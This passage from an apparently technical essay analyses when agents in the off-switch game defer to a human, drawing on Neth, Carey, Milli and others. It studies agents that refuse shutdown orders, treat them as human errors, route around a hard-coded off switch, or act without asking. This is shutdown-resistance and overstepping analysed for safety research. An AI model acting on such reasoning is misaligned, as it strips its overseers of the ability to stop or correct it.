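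Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, analyse this approximation for multivariate Gaussian posteriors. The approximation keeps each quantity's mean but gives it the variance it would have if all the others were known. They prove that this variance is never larger than the true one. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, illustrates the same shrinkage in two dimensions.

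If each saving has variance v and their correlation is ρ, the exact variance of the total is 2v(1 + ρ). The approximation shrinks each variance to v(1 − ρ²) and ignores the correlation, so its variance for the total is 2v(1 − ρ²), which is 1 − ρ times the exact variance. With a correlation of 0.75, the approximate variance is a quarter of the exact one, and σ falls from 1 to 0.5.

With a correlation of −0.75, the approximation instead multiplies the variance of the total by 1.75. Such a correlation could arise if the agent had good evidence about how many searches the user makes in total, but not about how they divide between letters and photos. More time saved on one would then mean less on the other. The approximation still shrinks each separate variance, but it leaves out the way the two uncertainties largely cancel in the exact calculation.

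| Belief about the total saving (mean 1 hour) | σ | Δ if the human makes no mistakes | Δ minus a waiting cost of 0.02 | Largest mean at which the agent waits, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Mean-field, correlation 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.016 | 0.5 |
| Mean-field, correlation −0.75 | 1.32 | 0.172 | 0.152 | 3.5 |

The same method can therefore weaken or strengthen the reason to wait. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that in linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the method overestimates the variance in some directions whenever it underestimates it in others. The ratio of approximate to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's main directions, is always 1. The file example has two such directions, the total of the savings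 and the difference between them. With a correlation of −0.75, the ratio is 1.75 for the total and 0.25 for the difference.

This pattern is bad for shutdown because the agent would ask too readily about familiar actions and not readily enough about unfamiliar ones. The agent has good evidence about the total, but it overstates its uncertainty about changes that depend on it, such as one that helps with both letters and photos. A change that makes letters easier to find and photos harder depends on the difference. The agent has little evidence about that and understates its uncertainty.

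Odgers and colleagues prove the first half of this pattern for any linear regression whose prior is equally uncertain in every direction. On inputs like those in the training data, the approximate variance is on average at least as large as the exact one. In an extreme case with 1,024 parameters and training data along a single line, the approximate predictions were almost as uncertain as if the model had seen no data. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs almost disappeared because it was spread over so many directions. An agent with such beliefs would keep asking about actions the user had already approved many times.

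Rescaling the variances cannot correct both errors. If the correlation is 0.75, multiplying the approximate variances by four corrects the variance of the total, but makes the variance of the difference 7 times its true value, up from 1.75 times. In tests on real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that the best match to the exact posterior required narrower beliefs on familiar inputs, and often wider ones on unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They trained a small network and a larger one on the same simple curve, and the larger one was much less certain where it had data.

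An approximation can fit well overall and still get Δ wrong. For ten quantities with pairwise correlations of 0.5, mean-field inference estimates the variance of their total at a tenth of its true value. This fraction approaches zero as the number of quantities grows. Margossian and Saul show that the mismatch the method minimises, divided by the number of quantities, also approaches zero. A developer who watched only that average would see the approximation improve while its estimate of the total became more overconfident.

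### Ensembles whose members agree

Ensembles are the most common way to measure the uncertainty of reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods. Suppose the agent has an ensemble of five networks that each estimate the value of reorganising the files, and it treats their estimates as equally likely values of U.

In the best case, the estimates are independent draws from the exact posterior. Each is positive with probability 0.84, so all five are positive with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%. When that happens, the agent sees no chance of harm and Δ is exactly zero. It is indifferent between waiting and acting, so any loss from waiting or any human error makes it act. With 20 networks, all the estimates would be positive only about 3% of the time.

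Averaged over many sets of five draws, the loss that waiting appears to prevent is still 0.083, so the ensemble is not biased against waiting on average. But the apparent benefit is zero in 42% of the sets and averages about 0.14 in the rest, so the agent sometimes overestimates the value of asking and often has no reason to ask.

The agent's reason to wait also depends on how it turns the five answers into a belief. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* use the mean of the members' scores as the estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. If the agent fitted a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, it would give some probability to a harmful outcome even when all five estimates were positive. If the human made no errors, Δ would then be above zero unless the five estimates were identical.

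Real networks are unlikely to be independent draws, because they usually share training data and design. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the errors that all members share from those specific to each one. Only the specific errors make the members disagree. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the error in the average of five members has a variance of 0.8, but the expected sample variance of their answers is only 0.25. An agent that used this disagreement as its measure of uncertainty would again understate σ by almost half.

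Adding more correlated members hardly helps. By the measure Afrin and Shihab use, five members with a correlation of 0.75 count as only 1.25 independent ones. They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error that varies from one answer to another, so finding it requires outside information or further assumptions. In the off-switch game, the human's decision supplies outside information, but an agent that trusts its members' agreement may not ask for it.

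### Errors in the mean

So far the approximate mean has been correct. Overestimating it can weaken the agent's reason to wait even if σ is exact. If the agent thinks the reorganisation will save 1.6 hours instead of 1, with σ still at 1, Δ falls from 0.083 to 0.023.

When an agent searches many candidate actions for one to propose, the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one whose value it has overestimated. Afrin and Shihab show that choosing the best of K candidates overstates its value by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v bounds the spread of the errors in the ensemble's average score. The bound assumes that those errors average zero before the selection and rarely take extreme values. With 100 candidates and v = 0.04, which corresponds to typical errors of 0.2 hours, the bound is about 0.6 hours. An exact posterior would already account for this effect, but an agent that used the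 winning score without correcting it would not. A more thorough search could then leave that agent with less reason to ask.

### What too much uncertainty costs

Since underestimating σ weakens the incentive to wait, a designer might make the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the agent first receives a noisy estimate of the action's value from the customer. Widening the spread of the agent's belief strengthened its incentive to wait, but the agent produced the most value on average when the spread matched that of the exact posterior. When the agent had more actions to choose from, achieving the same incentive to wait meant giving up more value.

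The earlier example of the designer and the unknown customer shows one reason. The action was worth 10 on average across customers, this customer's estimate was −10, and the exact posterior mean was 0. Suppose the designer makes the robot treat her estimate as three times as noisy as it is. The robot then gives the estimate a weight of one tenth, and its posterior mean becomes 8. With several actions to choose from, it would tend to propose what suits the average customer. She could refuse a bad proposal, but she still wouldn't get the better one that the robot had overlooked.

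Excess uncertainty also makes the agent ask when it should act. In the file example, suppose the exact σ is now 0.5 but the agent believes it is 1. With β = 0.25, the agent waits and loses 0.02 hours compared with acting. Overconfidence, the opposite error, led to a larger loss of 0.059 hours. With a human who makes no errors and a penalty of 0.02 for waiting, the loss is 0.016 from excess uncertainty and 0.063 from overconfidence. Which error is worse depends on the numbers, and an agent that asks about everything may also wear out its user's attention, which these formulas leave out.

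### Which conclusions survive small errors

By Theorem 1, if the human makes no mistakes and waiting is free, no error in the agent's posterior can make the agent expect acting at once to be strictly better than waiting. With any Gaussian posterior, however narrow, the agent expects waiting to be strictly better, but if its posterior is represented by only a few samples, it may be indifferent between the two.

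If waiting causes some loss, the agent's choice to wait is robust to errors in its beliefs only if Δ exceeds that loss by a clear margin. For bell-curve beliefs and an error-free human, an error in σ changes Δ by at most 0.4 times the error, and an error in μ changes it by at most half the error. In the file example, if waiting loses 0.02 hours, the margin is 0.063 hours, so any error in σ below about 0.16 hours leaves the choice unchanged.

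With a noisy human, the effect of an error depends on how close the agent's mean is to the threshold. Understating σ by 10% lowers the threshold by 19%, but an agent whose mean is well below the threshold still waits. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with a much smaller margin, in which an agent decides whether to launch an advertising campaign. The mean is 0.48, and σ and β are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.49, and launching at once is worth 0.48. Understating σ by slightly more than 2% would make this agent launch the campaign without asking.

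The least robust conclusion is that an agent will wait even when it is nearly sure its action is good. If the file agent expected to save three hours, with an exact σ of 1, its Δ would be about 0.0004 hours (under 1.5 seconds), which is less time than the user would need to read the question.

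## When the agent cannot rely on its own updating

The agents in the last examples did not suspect that they were misjudging their uncertainty. A more capable agent might suspect that it will mishandle the human's answer. It would then have a reason not to ask, because the answer could lead it to a worse choice than the one it would make now. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) argues that such doubts can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. Neth's later paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* applies the argument to the off-switch game.

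### Good's theorem and its premises

Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and that it raises that value if it might change the agent's choice. Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in an unpublished note.

Suppose two horses are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either wins $1 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong, so each bet is worth −$0.50 on average and the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a 3/4 chance if it rains and the other has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. After hearing a reliable forecast, a gambler can bet on the favoured horse, and that bet is worth 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25 on average. The forecast raises the expected value of her decision from zero to $0.25.

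Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the general proof to one inequality. Let p(e) be the probability of receiving answer e, and let V(a|e) be the expected utility of act a given that answer. Then

Σ p(e) max V(a|e) ≥ max Σ p(e) V(a|e)

where each maximum is over the available acts. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each answer. On the right, it picks a single act for all of them. An agent that hears the answer could still choose that single act every time, so the left side can't be smaller.

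This result is about averages, so true information can still mislead in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. If she learns only that it isn't raining, she goes out, and if it is windy she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining still raises her expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

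The theorem has several premises:

- The agent maximises expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that dislike unknown probabilities, sometimes prefer not to learn.
- The information is free, in that getting it changes neither the options nor their value. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
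- The information is true, and it picks out exactly one of a fixed set of mutually exclusive possibilities.
- The agent is certain that it will update exactly and then choose well. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him update on the opposite of whatever he learns, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act.

Pettigrew shows what can go wrong if the possible answers to a question overlap. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Someone who takes either answer at face value will put the chance of teal at one half. He will then expect to gain 0.5 from a bet that wins 3 on teal and loses 2 otherwise, although the bet actually loses 1/3 on average, so he would do better not to ask.

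### How doubt leads to refusal

Neth begins his argument against guaranteed deference by claiming that real agents will at best approximate exact updating, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will know this about itself. Whatever its computing power, an agent is a physical system that can malfunction, just as a person can have a stroke. If it assigned zero probability to a malfunction, no later evidence could make it suspect one.

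This argument depends on the agent's doubt about its own updating, whether or not that updating ever fails. Neth stipulates that the people in his examples do in fact always update exactly. Conversely, an agent that often updates incorrectly but is certain that it won't will still expect information to help.

An agent that doubts its own updating can be right to refuse information. In one example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Ann has to bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and she can watch the first toss before she bets. Under exact updating, whichever side lands first has a 2/3 chance of landing again. A small bet wins or loses $1, while a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. If Ann doesn't watch, no bet is worth more than zero. If she watches and updates exactly, she makes the small bet on the side she saw, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a dollar.

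But Ann might overreact and become 95% confident in the same side. She would then prefer the large bet, which is worth −2 under exact updating. (Neth uses 90%, at which the two bets have the same expected value.) If she assigns probability ε to overreacting, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7, or about 14%.

Neth also proves a stronger theorem: any non-zero probability of failing to update exactly makes it right to refuse information in some decision. He proves this by tailoring the decision to the failure. Suppose that, after some piece of evidence, exact updating would give a claim a probability of 50%, but the agent might end up at 70%. The agent is offered a bet that wins 4 if the claim is true, loses 6 if it is false, and is void if the evidence never appears. The bet is worth taking only above 60%. An agent that updates exactly or decides without looking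 at the evidence declines the bet, while an agent whose update fails accepts it, at an expected loss of 1. Looking at the evidence can therefore only do harm, however unlikely the failure is.

The theorem assumes that payoffs of any size are available. It also assumes that, given the evidence, failures are unrelated to which option is really best. This excludes lucky errors that bring the agent closer to the truth.

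### Approximate updates that an agent can trust

An inexact update does not always create this problem. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds whatever method the agent uses to update, provided that it trusts its future beliefs. Trusting them means that, on the supposition that it will end up 70% confident in a claim, the agent is 70% confident in the claim now.

Suppose the hotel assistant can't tell a firm refusal from a reluctant one, but knows what refusals mean on average and updates accordingly. It uses only part of the evidence, but it can trust the resulting belief, so it never expects to lose by asking. Neth's theorem requires the agent to become certain of the precise event it has learned, so the theorem does not cover this assistant.

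The household robot that used three random draws to estimate whether its owner's papers mattered fails Skyrms's condition. One time in eight, its estimate is zero when the exact probability is 50%. If the robot now supposes that this will happen, it gains no reason to think that the papers are rubbish. Neth's argument therefore requires both that real agents only approximate Bayes' rule, which they do, and that their present beliefs give them no reason to trust the resulting errors.

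### How much a small chance of failure matters

Neth's theorem establishes that some decision exists in which doubt defeats the value of information. For a particular decision, a simple bound shows how much doubt is too much. Let V be the value of asking for an agent that updates exactly, and let δ be the probability that the update fails. Let L be the most that a failure can lose on average, compared with the choice that the exact posterior supports. Since nothing is lost when the update succeeds, doubt lowers the value of asking by at most δL. Asking therefore remains worthwhile whenever

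δ < V/L

If failures are more likely in the situations where they do the most harm, L has to be the largest loss in any single outcome, not an average.

In Ann's case, V is 1/3. A failure replaces a bet worth 1/3 with one worth −2, so L is 7/3 and V/L is 1/7, the same threshold as before. Multiplying the stakes of the large bet by 100 leaves V unchanged but raises L to about 200, and the threshold falls to 1 in 601. In the bet Neth constructs for his theorem, V is zero, so any positive δ is too large.

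For any error rate δ above zero, asking is a mistake in some decision, one where V is small enough or L is large enough. This does not imply that the agent will refuse to ask in the decisions it actually meets. For any given decision with positive V and finite L, asking is still right if δ is small enough, and a designer can try to make it so. But how small δ must be depends on the decision, so no single error rate above zero is safe for all of them.

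A designer can get a guarantee for a limited set of tasks. In the file example, asking was worth 0.083 hours to an agent with the exact posterior. If misreading the user's answer can lose her at most four hours, the agent still has a reason to ask as long as its failure rate is below about 2%. Limiting what the agent can do to her files lowers L, so the agent can tolerate a higher failure rate. But this won't help much when the agent is nearly sure an action is good, because V is then close to zero.

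### Misleading answers and the second hotel

Doubts about updating matter only if the agent has to update after the answer, which it never does in the basic off-switch game. Neth's other argument applies even in that game. The assistant may be certain that it updates exactly but uncertain whether the traveller's answer reflects what she wants, because the line may be noisy or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

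In Neth's second hotel example, even a little unreliability can remove the assistant's reason to wait. The assistant considers all values of the booking from −10 to 90 equally likely. The booking is good with probability 0.9, with an average value of 45, and bad with probability 0.1, with an average value of −5, so booking at once is worth 40. If the traveller's answers are reliable, waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

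Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the booking is good or bad. Good bookings go ahead with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This is below 40 if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, in which case the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking.

An objector might call an error rate above 1% too pessimistic. Neth replies that the same thing happens at any rate above zero if the assistant is confident enough. Shifting the range of values while keeping its width at 100 shows how quickly the tolerable error rate falls:

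| Range of values | Chance that the booking is good | Gain from a reliable answer | Average loss from a wrong answer | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 8 | 26 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 0.5 | 41 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 0.005 | 49 | 0.01% |

As the assistant becomes more confident, it has less to gain from a correct refusal and more to lose from a mistaken one.

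The calculation is the same if the traveller always answers truthfully but the assistant makes the final decision and mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, with probability ε. Good bookings again go ahead with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε, so waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε. A developer who saw only which bookings went ahead could not tell a misleading traveller from an assistant that misreads her. The remedies differ, since a clearer question might help the traveller but would not stop the assistant from misreading her answers.

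Designers might try to build an agent that ignores the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts that this is practical, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology. Giving the agent a wrong model of people also creates problems.

### Deferring and listening

In the second hotel result, the assistant prefers not to wait for an answer, even though the answer is free and the assistant is certain that it updates exactly. Neth reconciles this with Good's theorem by distinguishing deferring from learning. The theorem covers only an agent that listens and then chooses from its original options, whereas an agent that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway.

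With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. Listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant books the hotel whether the traveller approves or refuses. It books even after a refusal because there is still a 16% chance that the traveller would have liked the hotel, which makes the booking worth about 2.8 on average. As in the first hotel example, an assistant that keeps control stops obeying refusals at the same error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile, here about 1.2%.

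Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) describe deference similarly in *Deference Done Better*. Someone defers to an expert if she would rather make any decision by the expert's opinions than by her own, as if she were giving the expert power of attorney. They note that people also defer on some questions and not others, trusting a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For an off switch to work, the agent needs to defer only on whether to stop, but it has to hand over that decision rather than just consider the human's opinion.

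The distinction matters even more if the agent has another way to learn what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such an agent may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide. The agent would still value information about her preferences, but it would no longer need her to be able to stop it.

If the agent keeps control, the harm from a bad update depends on its direction. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) contrasts underreaction, where the agent's new belief falls between its prior and the exact posterior, with overreaction, where it goes past the exact posterior. He cites earlier proofs that an underreacting agent never does worse with some information than with none. For an overreacting agent, there is always some decision in which information does unlimited harm. Neth's constructed bet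 can also harm an underreacting agent, but only because the bet is void unless the evidence appears, which makes its payoff depend on the evidence. In the off-switch game, the payoff depends only on the action's value and whether the action goes ahead.

Underreaction is still a serious fault in an agent with an off switch. In the first hotel example, a reliable refusal should lower the booking's average value from 10 to −20. If the assistant moves its belief less than a third of the way, the average stays above zero and the assistant books anyway. The traveller's refusal then has no effect, though she is no worse off than if the assistant had never asked.

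Overreaction can have the opposite effect. In the second hotel example with a 2% error rate, an assistant that wrongly treats a refusal as perfectly reliable cancels the booking, as the traveller asked. By its own earlier beliefs, this loses 0.32 on average. Listening has no value here for an assistant that updates exactly, so even a tiny chance of overreacting to a refusal and obeying it makes the assistant prefer not to ask.

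### Whether rare failures matter

Neth considers the objection that an agent might still defer in almost every case, which would make the exceptions too rare to worry about. He replies that a single exception could be catastrophic, because a powerful agent might change the world irreversibly. His example, from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that was confident in the plan and slightly doubtful of the answer might carry out the plan without asking.

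High stakes also increase the value of asking, if the agent knows about them. Suppose such a plan has a 99.9% chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth 8.99, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 9.99. The agent should wait unless the answer is wrong more than about 9% of the time. This agent tolerates far more error than the assistant in the second hotel example, even though it is much more confident that its action is good.

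However, if the agent wrongly puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, the tolerable error rate falls to about 0.01%. The catastrophic exceptions are therefore most likely where the agent's prior is wrong. The off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to specify their preferences correctly. Neth points out that if answers can mislead, the designers have to get the prior right instead, and presumes that this is just as hard.

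He also replies that nobody has given good reasons to think exceptions are extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. This reply is weaker, because misleading signals can be common without making an agent refuse to defer. In the first hotel example, the assistant should wait even if nearly a third of the answers are wrong. How much the frequency of misleading signals matters depends on what the agent could gain from a correct answer and lose from a wrong one.

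Neth asks defenders of the approach to show that AI agents are very likely to maximise expected utility, to be certain of updating exactly, and to have perfect access to human preferences. The δL bound shows that the last two conditions are stricter than necessary. Failures of updating and misleading answers only have to be rare enough, compared with V/L, in the decisions the agent will face. A defender would still have to estimate those error rates and show that the agent's prior accounts for the serious risks, because Good's theorem does not do either.

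## Shutdown failures that exact updating does not remove

An agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly, be correctly certain that it will keep doing so, and still refuse to shut down. It may refuse because of its model of the human or because of what it and the human each know. A refusal alone therefore does not show that approximation is the cause.

### A sign error in the reward function

Carey gives a clear example based on a single programming mistake. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ (theta) is a fact about her preferences that only she knows. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50.

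The robot has the right prior over θ and updates it exactly on what the human recommends. But there is a 10% chance, independent of θ, that its reward function has a plus sign where the minus sign should be, and the robot does not account for this possibility. A robot with this fault values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

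The sign error coincides with the harmful value of θ in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of these, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. At best, she gets 2 in the 50% of cases where θ is 0, and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the robot works properly, which contributes 1.45. Her expected payoff is therefore at most −1.05. With these payoffs, she would be better off without the robot unless the chance of a sign error were below about 6%.

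An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot values continuing at 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it carries on. Because its reward function makes shutting down wrong in both cases, Bayes' rule leads it to treat the human's order as one of her rare mistakes.

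The outcome changes if the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, even though the robot's beliefs are no better than before. The human can then recommend the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hard-coding works only if the robot cannot avoid the order. If the faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a route on which the human cannot stop it, it takes that route, and the result is again −2.5. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes working robots shut down too, so the human gains nothing. He also considers a reward equal to what the robot expects to get by carrying on. With that reward, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids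 the switch if doing so would leave it slightly better off, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

Approximation can contribute to such failures. Carey expects designers to need heuristics and approximations, which would have to be free of bugs and let the agent learn every important parameter in any future situation where its values might be wrong. A shortcut that drops a hypothesis to save computing time creates a misspecified model, which exact updating cannot repair. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify. It would work even if the prior or the reward function were wrong, and the agent would have some small incentive to keep it.

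### Preferences that the model leaves out

A robot that updates exactly and has a correct model will sometimes disobey a fallible human, to her benefit. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in every round and either follows it or does something else. They proved that if the robot's model is right, its best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected value under its posterior over the human's preferences. On average, this policy never does worse than following every order, and the two are identical only if the human never errs.

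Obedience can be the better policy when a robot's model omits something the human cares about. Suppose the robot can turn the heating up, turn it down or leave it alone, and its model covers only warmth and cost. Turning the heating up increases both, and turning it down reduces both by the same amount. If turning it up is worth v on balance, turning it down is worth −v and leaving it alone is worth 0. Unless v is exactly zero, one of the two changes looks better to the robot than leaving the heating alone.

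Now the owner orders the robot to leave the heating alone because an engineer is repairing the boiler. No weighting of warmth against cost makes leaving it alone the single best option, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and adjusts the heating. Using an abstract example with the same structure, Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on an estimate of a person's preferences can't follow an order if no preferences in its model would make the ordered action best. This holds even if the estimate comes from an exact posterior.

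They also ran simulations in which the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than a robot with the right model, but in the long run they still gained the full benefit of acting on their own estimates. This suggests that it is better to give a robot too many features than too few, although a larger model makes exact updating harder.

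The simulated robots approximated exact updating with the maximum likelihood estimate, the single set of preferences that best fits the orders so far, which takes less computation than averaging over the whole posterior. This approximation was safer than the exact method in two respects. First, the approximate robot obeys the human's first order whenever some preferences in the model would make that order best, while an exact robot may refuse because its prior strongly favors another action. Second, a wrong estimate of β, the human error parameter, does not change the approximate robot's choices, because it only rescales all the estimated preferences together. It can change an exact robot's choices, because that robot uses β to weigh the human's orders against its prior. Replacing an approximate method with an exact one could therefore make a robot less obedient.

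Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. The order to leave the heating alone would fail this check. If too many orders fail, the robot is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it switches to acting on its own estimates. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this method, called policy mixing, improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

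Carey describes a fault that the check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats switching off and going on standby as a single action, and the robot goes on standby whenever it chooses that action. During the trial period, the human repeatedly orders the robot to switch off, and it correctly predicts this single action every time. It therefore passes the check, and from then on it goes on standby whenever she wants it off.

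### Reading the human too literally

A robot can also have the right list of possible goals but a wrong model of how the human pursues them. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a human and a robot building a structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one before the robot adds another. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

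The robot assumes that she places her block as if she were building alone. If she wants the low shape, she will put it at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she might equally well start at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if she wants the low shape. If the robot's prior probability for the low shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

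With a prior of 0.3 on the low shape, the posterior is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top. She has no move that gets her the low shape, because if she put her block on top instead, the robot would rule out the low shape and complete the tall one.

The same thing happens whenever the prior is below one third, because a block at the side then leaves the posterior below one half. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes that the human never makes a mistake, so assuming better judgement would not raise the ceiling.

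More computing time would not help either, because the robot's calculation is already exact. If the human really does build as if she were alone, the robot's choice is the best available, even though it builds the wrong shape 30% of the time. The problem arises when she tries to correct the robot and it does not treat her move as a message. This game has no off switch, so it illustrates a failure to accept correction within one step, not resistance to shutdown.

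Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the human chooses her move with a robot's reaction in mind. Suppose she expects a robot that interprets her moves literally and sometimes picks the option it considers worse. With a prior of 0.3 and a moderate amount of noise, this robot would place its block on top about 54% of the time after she starts at the side, and at the side about 88% of the time after she starts on top. If each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, a human who wants the tall shape expects about 1.08 from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top.

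She would therefore start on top, so a block at the side can only mean that she wants the low shape. A robot that reasons this way and assumes she is perfectly rational raises its probability for the low shape from 0.3 to 1 after one block, and then completes that shape.

The guarantee covers only what Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable games, in which each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and the human loses nothing by signalling. They leave to future work games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

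The remedy also replaces one assumption about the human with another. If she did build as if she were alone, she would start half of the tall shapes at the side, and the new robot would wrongly infer that she wanted the low one. With a prior of 0.3 for the low shape, it would be wrong in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of cases, slightly more often than the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac argue that even if its model is inaccurate, such a robot gives her more control over the result because it responds more to what she does.

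### What the human cannot see

Theorem 1 assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption while keeping her rational and the payoffs shared. In one example, she wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

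| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her decision can depend only on her version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. The human approves modern code only on version 2.0, so it is worth 5/2 = 2.5 on average. The average of the two is 1.75, and the paper proves that no other pair of policies does better. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human on legacy code, although neither makes any error in reasoning.

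This failure would go away if the assistant could tell her which type of code it had written. She could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The paper proves that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Partly improving the human's information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The best achievable value rises from 1 to 4/3, but only if the assistant asks less often.

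This helps her, as measured by the game's payoffs. The paper cautions that these payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, in which case avoiding her decision could still be a concern. The results also assume optimal play, so an algorithm that fails to find the best policy might behave differently.

### When the agent can learn the same facts elsewhere

In the basic game, the agent can learn more about the action's value only from the human's decision. Suppose instead that the hotel assistant from the first example can read the traveller's emails, which reveal whether the booking is good or bad with 95% reliability. Acting on the emails alone is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7. Waiting for a traveller who never errs is still worth 18, so the advantage of waiting falls from 8 to 1.3.

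If the traveller makes mistakes, the emails can remove the assistant's reason to ask her. Suppose her β is 10, a value at which the assistant would ask if it had no emails to read. Favourable emails raise the probability that the booking is good from 60% to about 97%. The values of bad bookings are still spread evenly from −40 to 0 and those of good ones from 0 to 60, and she errs mostly on bookings with values close to zero. Asking would now avoid an expected loss of about 0.6 from bad bookings, but her mistaken refusals of good ones would lose about 1.3 in expectation. An assistant that updates exactly therefore books the hotel without asking.

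### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised a more general objection of this kind, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. The objection concerns an agent that updates properly, so better approximations would not resolve it.

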